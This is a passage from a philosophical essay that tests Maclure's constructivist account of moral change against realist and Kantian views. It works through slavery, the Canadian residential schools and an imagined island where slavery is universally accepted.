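Maclure says only that the history suggests this conclusion, and he admits that he probably can't show that his rivals are unable to explain the change. A realist can accept the first three premises and the history behind them without accepting the conclusion, because the premises are about how Canadians came to judge that the schools were wrong, while the conclusion is about what makes that judgement true. Similarly, sick workers campaigned for decades against companies that had every reason to deny that asbestos was dangerous. Their campaign helps explain why governments banned asbestos, which had been killing people all along.

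Maclure could answer that people came to believe asbestos was dangerous partly because it had damaged people's lungs. If the wrongness of the schools played no such part in changing Canadians' minds, there is less reason to believe in it as an independent fact. This reply is fair, but it works only against realists who think moral facts have effects. Enoch thinks they have none, and Kantians don't need them to have any.

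Maclure also asks why people took so long to recognise the equal worth of Indigenous peoples if that worth was an independent fact. Realists can answer with his own third premise. If self-interest leads people to rationalise an arrangement, it can also stop them noticing that the arrangement is unjust.

### Did the injustice of slavery help to end it?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts don't explain anything, not even our moral beliefs. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat immediately thinks that it is wrong. Harman held that her psychology fully explains the thought, whether or not the act really is wrong. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a good deal, including the rise of opposition to slavery.

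Slavery is ancient, but Sturgeon says vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. This opposition came mainly from Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America, although there were slaves throughout the New World. Sturgeon explains this by saying that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms of slavery in Latin America. His test, as described in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is to assume for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and ask what would have happened if they had been different. He thinks the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

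The comparison with Latin America is historically questionable, since sugar plantations in Brazil killed people much faster than tobacco plantations in Virginia did. Even if it is right, Harman's followers will say that the whippings and the separation of families explain the opposition, and that calling these things wrong adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon answers that the badness of slavery consists in such things. Slavery could not have been less bad while remaining just as cruel, so the cruelty and the badness are not competing explanations.

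This is a good answer to Harman, but it doesn't help much against a constructivist. Maclure can agree that the cruelty of slavery was unjust and turned people against it. He denies only that it would be unjust regardless of people's attitudes, and events would have gone the same way whether or not he is right about that. *Moral Explanations* gives "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as an example of something a historian might say, but a historian could say it without being a realist.

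Maclure quotes a different reply to Sturgeon, from the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. She argues that slavery lasted so long because people were willing to ignore the suffering of others, and were to blame for doing so, not because they failed to perceive a property of "wrongness". This describes most slaveholders better than the idea that they lacked moral information. But if injustice consists partly in suffering, as Sturgeon thinks, then people who ignored the suffering were also ignoring the injustice. Moody-Adams's position also fits awkwardly with Maclure's, because her book sets out to defend a conception of moral objectivity and rejects relativism, as Feleppa (2000) notes in *Book Review*. And if slaveholders were to blame for ignoring suffering, that suffering presumably already mattered morally, whatever their society thought.

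Moody-Adams calls this kind of wilful blindness "affected ignorance". Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, agrees that it is common but doubts that it explains every case. Aristotle benefited from slavery and so had good reason not to look closely at it, yet he examined it, rejected the usual Greek justifications, and still concluded that some people were slaves by nature. Benson also imagines a Greek slave raised to think of himself as another man's equipment. To question slavery, he would first have to see it as an institution that people could change, and it is hard to see where he would have got that idea. Benson thinks it would be unfair to expect him to know that slavery is wrong.

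Benson excuses the slave for not knowing that slavery was wrong, which assumes that it was. Much of the appeal of relativism about societies comes from reluctance to blame people for beliefs they grew up with. Realists can be just as reluctant, because an institution can be unjust without a particular person being to blame for accepting it.

### The first person to object

In real slave societies some people always resisted, so it is hard to tell whether the injustice depended on their resistance. We can instead imagine an island where everybody accepts slavery, including the enslaved. None of the islanders' other values count against it, and no amount of reflection would change their minds. Then an owner sells an enslaved woman's child, and the shock changes what she values. She says slavery is unjust, and nobody agrees.

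A realist will say that the woman is right and that slavery was unjust before she noticed. Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, calls this position "Dogmatic Realism". One objection Wilson lists is that it would be strange if the wrongness of slavery had been a truth at the time of the big bang. A realist can reply that the general truth is only conditional, meaning that if anyone owns people, that is unjust. Wilson also asks how the few early opponents of slavery could have been justified in their belief before anyone had tested the arguments on both sides. This is a better objection, but it concerns whether the woman *knows* that slavery is unjust, and her belief could be true without being knowledge. A naturalist can add that she has excellent evidence, because she has learned what slavery does to people.

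Korsgaard would also say the woman is right, but she would deny that the island is possible as described, because she thinks the owners are already committed to valuing everyone's humanity. The woman could appeal to that commitment, but only if the disputed steps in Korsgaard's argument hold.

On Street's view, the woman now has reason to resist because her values have changed. Her owner still has no reason to free her, because his values haven't changed, and she is mistaken if she tells him that he does.

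The island case is hardest for Maclure. For him, slavery is unjust in Canada because Canadians have established the equal dignity of human beings, and the islanders have not. Nothing, it seems, could make the woman's claim true. Suppose she wins people over, and fifty years later the islanders abolish slavery and write equal dignity into their laws. On Maclure's view, slavery is now unjust there, but was she right when she first said so?

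Both possible answers are hard to accept. If the injustice began with the new practice, she was wrong, and her movement succeeded by persuading people of something false until enough of them believed it to make it true. If the new standard also applies to the past, she was right, but only because she won. Had the owners crushed her movement, the sale of her child would never have been unjust.

Maclure might say that the woman was making a demand. The first person to suggest using shells as money is proposing a practice, not describing one, and campaigners do often propose new practices. But the woman demands a change because she thinks the sale of her child was already wrong, whether or not people come to agree with her.

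In real cases it would also be hard to say when a value came into existence. Antislavery sentiment was widespread by the 1780s, but in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* the historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses that people can hold such a view and still be far from acting on it. He thinks they more often find ways to justify what makes them uncomfortable. Parliament did not pass a law to abolish slavery in most British colonies until 1833. On Maclure's view, slavery might have become unjust when opinion turned, when Parliament voted or at some point in between. Nobody minds that money also has no exact starting date, but it is stranger to think that whether someone was wronged in 1800 depends on how we settle when a value began.

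### Dissent and the boundaries of a society

Maclure admits that his theory offers no way to criticise a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas, people who consistently value cruelty. He replies that real societies are morally mixed, so their members can generally find grounds for criticising unfair institutions.

This reply works well for the residential schools. In 1920 the Canadian government gave officials the power to make Indigenous children attend. A Cree mother who said they had no right to take her son could appeal to what most Canadians believed about their own families. If Canadian values already implied that the policy was wrong, Maclure can say that she was right long before most Canadians agreed with her. But then the struggle against the schools looks less like creating a new value and more like trying to get people to apply one they already had. That weakens his argument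 from moral change, at least in this case.

It is also unclear which society's values count. The mother belonged to a Cree community, and the schools' purpose was to separate children from communities like hers. Taking her son was plainly wrong by that community's standards, but a kindness by the standards of the officials who took him. If the relevant society is Canada as a whole, her people's values are those of a minority within a state that had imposed its rule on them. Anyone who makes moral truth depend on a society has to say where one society ends and another begins, and in colonial cases that boundary is part of the dispute.

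A more serious problem is that a government can remove dissent. The island differs from Virginia mainly in having no dissenters and no principles for them to appeal to. If slavery is unjust in Virginia only because Virginians had these, a government that eliminated them would make its institutions just, or at least no longer unjust. Governments have tried this. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and Benson points out that oppressive practices last partly because they hide the evidence against them. The residential schools separated children from the people most likely to teach them that the policy was wrong. If the schools had succeeded completely, there might have been nobody left to object, and most of us would think that made the policy worse.

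### Judging others by our own standards

Contextualists can also say that we can condemn the islanders without their agreement. Maclure cites a passage in which Street says that some conceivable agents would have reason to enslave a race, but that if we ever met them, the rest of us would have reason to band together and lock them up. So someone who thinks reasons depend on people's values doesn't have to tolerate everyone else's values, a point that critics of relativism often miss.

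But the officials who ran the residential schools were also judging another society by their own standards, and they had the power to act on their judgment. A contextualist can say that the officials were wrong by our standards, but they could have said the same about us by theirs. To show that one side was mistaken and not merely different, the contextualist needs something that both sides have reason to accept. Sometimes the contextualist can find it, as when the officials' own beliefs about families counted against what they were doing. Otherwise, the only difference left between the two sides may be which one has more power.

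Past societies raise a further difficulty, because nobody can now punish the slaveholders of ancient Rome. Wilson describes an antirealist for whom condemning them is as idle as regretting that Victorian ladies had to wear whalebone corsets. Wilson disagrees, arguing that human beings as a group have learned that slavery is wrong, just as "we" have put a man on the moon, although most people had nothing to do with it. Wilson also argues that if ancient slavery had not been wrong, we would have learned nothing about it since, which is plainly false.

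Wilson thinks that deciding who belongs to this "we" is a practical choice. He reports Bernard Williams as arguing that it is meaningless to say the Aztecs were wrong to kill their captives and eat their hearts. Wilson explains this by saying that modern readers have no historical connection with the Aztecs, so there is no group that could have learned the lesson together. Harman thought that Hitler was outside our morality too, but Wilson disagrees, because Hitler belonged to a European society that has since learned from what he did.

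The idea of collective learning explains why abolition feels different from a change of fashion. But a captive on an Aztec altar was either wronged or not, and this can't depend on whom later readers choose to call "us". Learning also seems to require something to learn. Wilson's example of a beginner learning the piano may suggest an answer, because a person can acquire a skill without discovering new facts. Still, pianists judge performances by standards that musicians share, and the islanders share no standard by which giving up slavery would be an improvement.

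### Reasons to go along with oppression

Manne's requirement that practices serve human flourishing was meant to stop slavery from giving enslaved people reasons to obey. Dular distinguishes two standards for theories that draw reasons from shared practices. The stricter one requires that it be impossible for an oppressive practice to give anyone reasons, while the weaker one requires only that this not happen in ordinary circumstances. Dular applies only the weaker standard, and thinks that Manne's theory and an earlier one by Kenneth Walden both fail it.

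In a 2012 paper, Walden argues that behaviour counts as action only if other people can make sense of it. People constantly interpret one another and adjust what they do so that others will understand them. Once this process settles into a fairly stable social order, its members have reason to act as that order requires. This seems to mean that people in a stable racist society have reason to uphold racism. Walden replies that such societies are less stable than they look. The Jim Crow system of segregation in the American South, for example, rested on false beliefs about biology that new scholarship on race undermined.

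Dular objects that the scholarship might easily never have appeared, since ideologies tend to perpetuate themselves. Research also could not refute some oppressive beliefs, such as the belief that those in power should stay in power. These objections are convincing, and ancient slavery, which lasted many centuries, is a further difficulty for Walden. He also thinks that dissenters change a social order by acting at the margins of what others can understand, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat, and that people will dismiss them as mad if they go much further. That may be true as a prediction, but Walden also makes being understood a condition of acting at all. The woman on the island might then be too far out of step to count as an agent, let alone as someone who is right.

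Dular's own proposal, "Looping Social Constructivism", gives every role in a practice equal power over its rules. She idealises the structure of the practice but not the people in it, who keep their own values. So on the island, people with an equal say might still vote to keep slavery. Dular could reply that nobody with an equal say over her own rights is really a slave. That seems right, but it brings back the problem that she assumes equality from the start. By the weaker demand, the island is too far-fetched to count against Dular. It does count against a theory of what makes slavery unjust, because such a theory must also cover what would be true there.

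In *The Right and the Wren*, Peterson and Samuel (2021) look for something that every shared practice must contain. A wren sorts things into food and danger for itself alone, whereas people who share a language sort things together, each treating the others' view of what is dangerous or sharp as bearing directly on the right answer. Like Samuel in his later paper, they argue that nobody could have reasons without such mutual recognition. They conclude that anyone who has reasons is answerable to other people's lives and pain, even if this doesn't settle the hard cases.

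If Peterson and Samuel are right, the islanders already had a reason not to sell the woman's child, whatever their customs were. Maclure would find it very useful to be able to say this. But a slaveholder could trust an enslaved cook's judgement about whether the meat was safe and still give no weight to her grief. Peterson and Samuel have to show that recognising her judgement leads to recognising that her grief matters. If they can, some moral requirements will hold in every society whatever its history, and Maclure would have to accept a good part of the Kantian view he set out to replace.

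### What could count as progress?

*Moral progress in beliefs and practices* observes that philosophers disagree about whether moral progress exists, but agree that the abolition of slavery would be an example if it does. It also acknowledges that slavery continues in new forms, some of which are worse in certain respects than the old ones. Realists and constructivists both need to explain what made abolition an improvement.

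For realists, people make moral progress when their beliefs and institutions come closer to truths that held all along. This defines progress clearly but gives little help in recognising it, because we can check our moral beliefs only against other moral beliefs. Those who set up the residential schools thought they were bringing progress to Indigenous children. In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma warns that people who expect progress to make all societies alike can invoke it to justify such policies, and argues that societies can improve without becoming alike. Realists can agree, since there may be many acceptable ways to live. Wilson gives the example of caring for old people, which some societies leave to the family and others to care homes. Each arrangement has its advantages, and humanity may never learn that one is better.

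Kantians can say that people make progress when they come to act on principles to which reason had already committed them. On this view, abolition was progress even for slaveholders who never accepted it, because it brought their conduct closer to what their own reason required. Kant did not think such progress was inevitable, but on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he thought it possible if people reason well and live under institutions that keep the peace.

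Street can say that a person improves by correcting factual mistakes and making her values more consistent. But a cruel man who overcame his occasional pity would improve in the same sense. If his deepest values changed and he became kind, he would be better by his new values and worse by his old ones, and on Street's view there is no third standard for judging between them.

Maclure says that his theory needs further work on the notion of moral progress. His account of coherence suggests that a society might make progress by bringing its laws into line with its principles. But a society can also remove a contradiction between the two by giving up the principle. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the American founders had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. The Confederacy's principles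 therefore fit slavery better than those of the Declaration of Independence had. Maclure needs something besides coherence to explain why this was not progress.

Morality could also be a way of solving problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks moral rules arose to deal with "altruism failures", in which members of a group don't act in ways that acknowledge each other's interests. People make progress when they find rules that better prevent these failures. This requires no independent moral facts, and it fits what Maclure says about morality's origins in cooperation. Slavery looks like an enormous altruism failure, but only if enslaved people count as members of the group, and slaveholders denied that they did, at least as equals. Kitcher would have to explain why the slaveholders were wrong about this, and their failure to cooperate with people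 they had excluded doesn't explain it.

*The dynamics of moral progress* (2019) offers an account on which moral progress is always local. The account doesn't presuppose realism, and it separates changes in belief from changes in social practice less sharply than Moody-Adams does. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports an emerging consensus that progress is possible but neither inevitable nor linear. This modest idea should suit contextualists, because they don't expect all societies to be heading for the same destination. But the claim that progress is local doesn't explain why a local change from slavery to freedom is better than the reverse.

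Maclure suggests that the reflection he calls for might begin with Moody-Adams's *Moral Progress and Human Agency* (2017), which argues that people have to believe moral progress is possible to be confident that their actions can do any moral good. This seems true of most campaigners, but, as with Enoch's argument from deliberation, needing a belief doesn't show that it is true. What campaigners hope for also matters. On Maclure's view, the woman on the island can hope that slavery will *become* unjust because of what she does, but she would probably say that it is already unjust and that she is trying to end it.

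Progress can also be undone. Maclure calls morality an "ever-precarious collective achievement", and imagines a caste of people enhanced by gene editing and artificial intelligence who seize power and give themselves the privileges of the old nobility. He finds it hard to see how people could lose the right to equal dignity except by force. But force may be needed only at first. Suppose that after two hundred years everyone, including those at the bottom, has grown up with the new order and accepts it. Realists and Kantians can say that these people live under an injustice that none of them recognises. Maclure can say that the order is unjust by the standards of Canada today, but it would not be unjust by the standards of the people who live under it.
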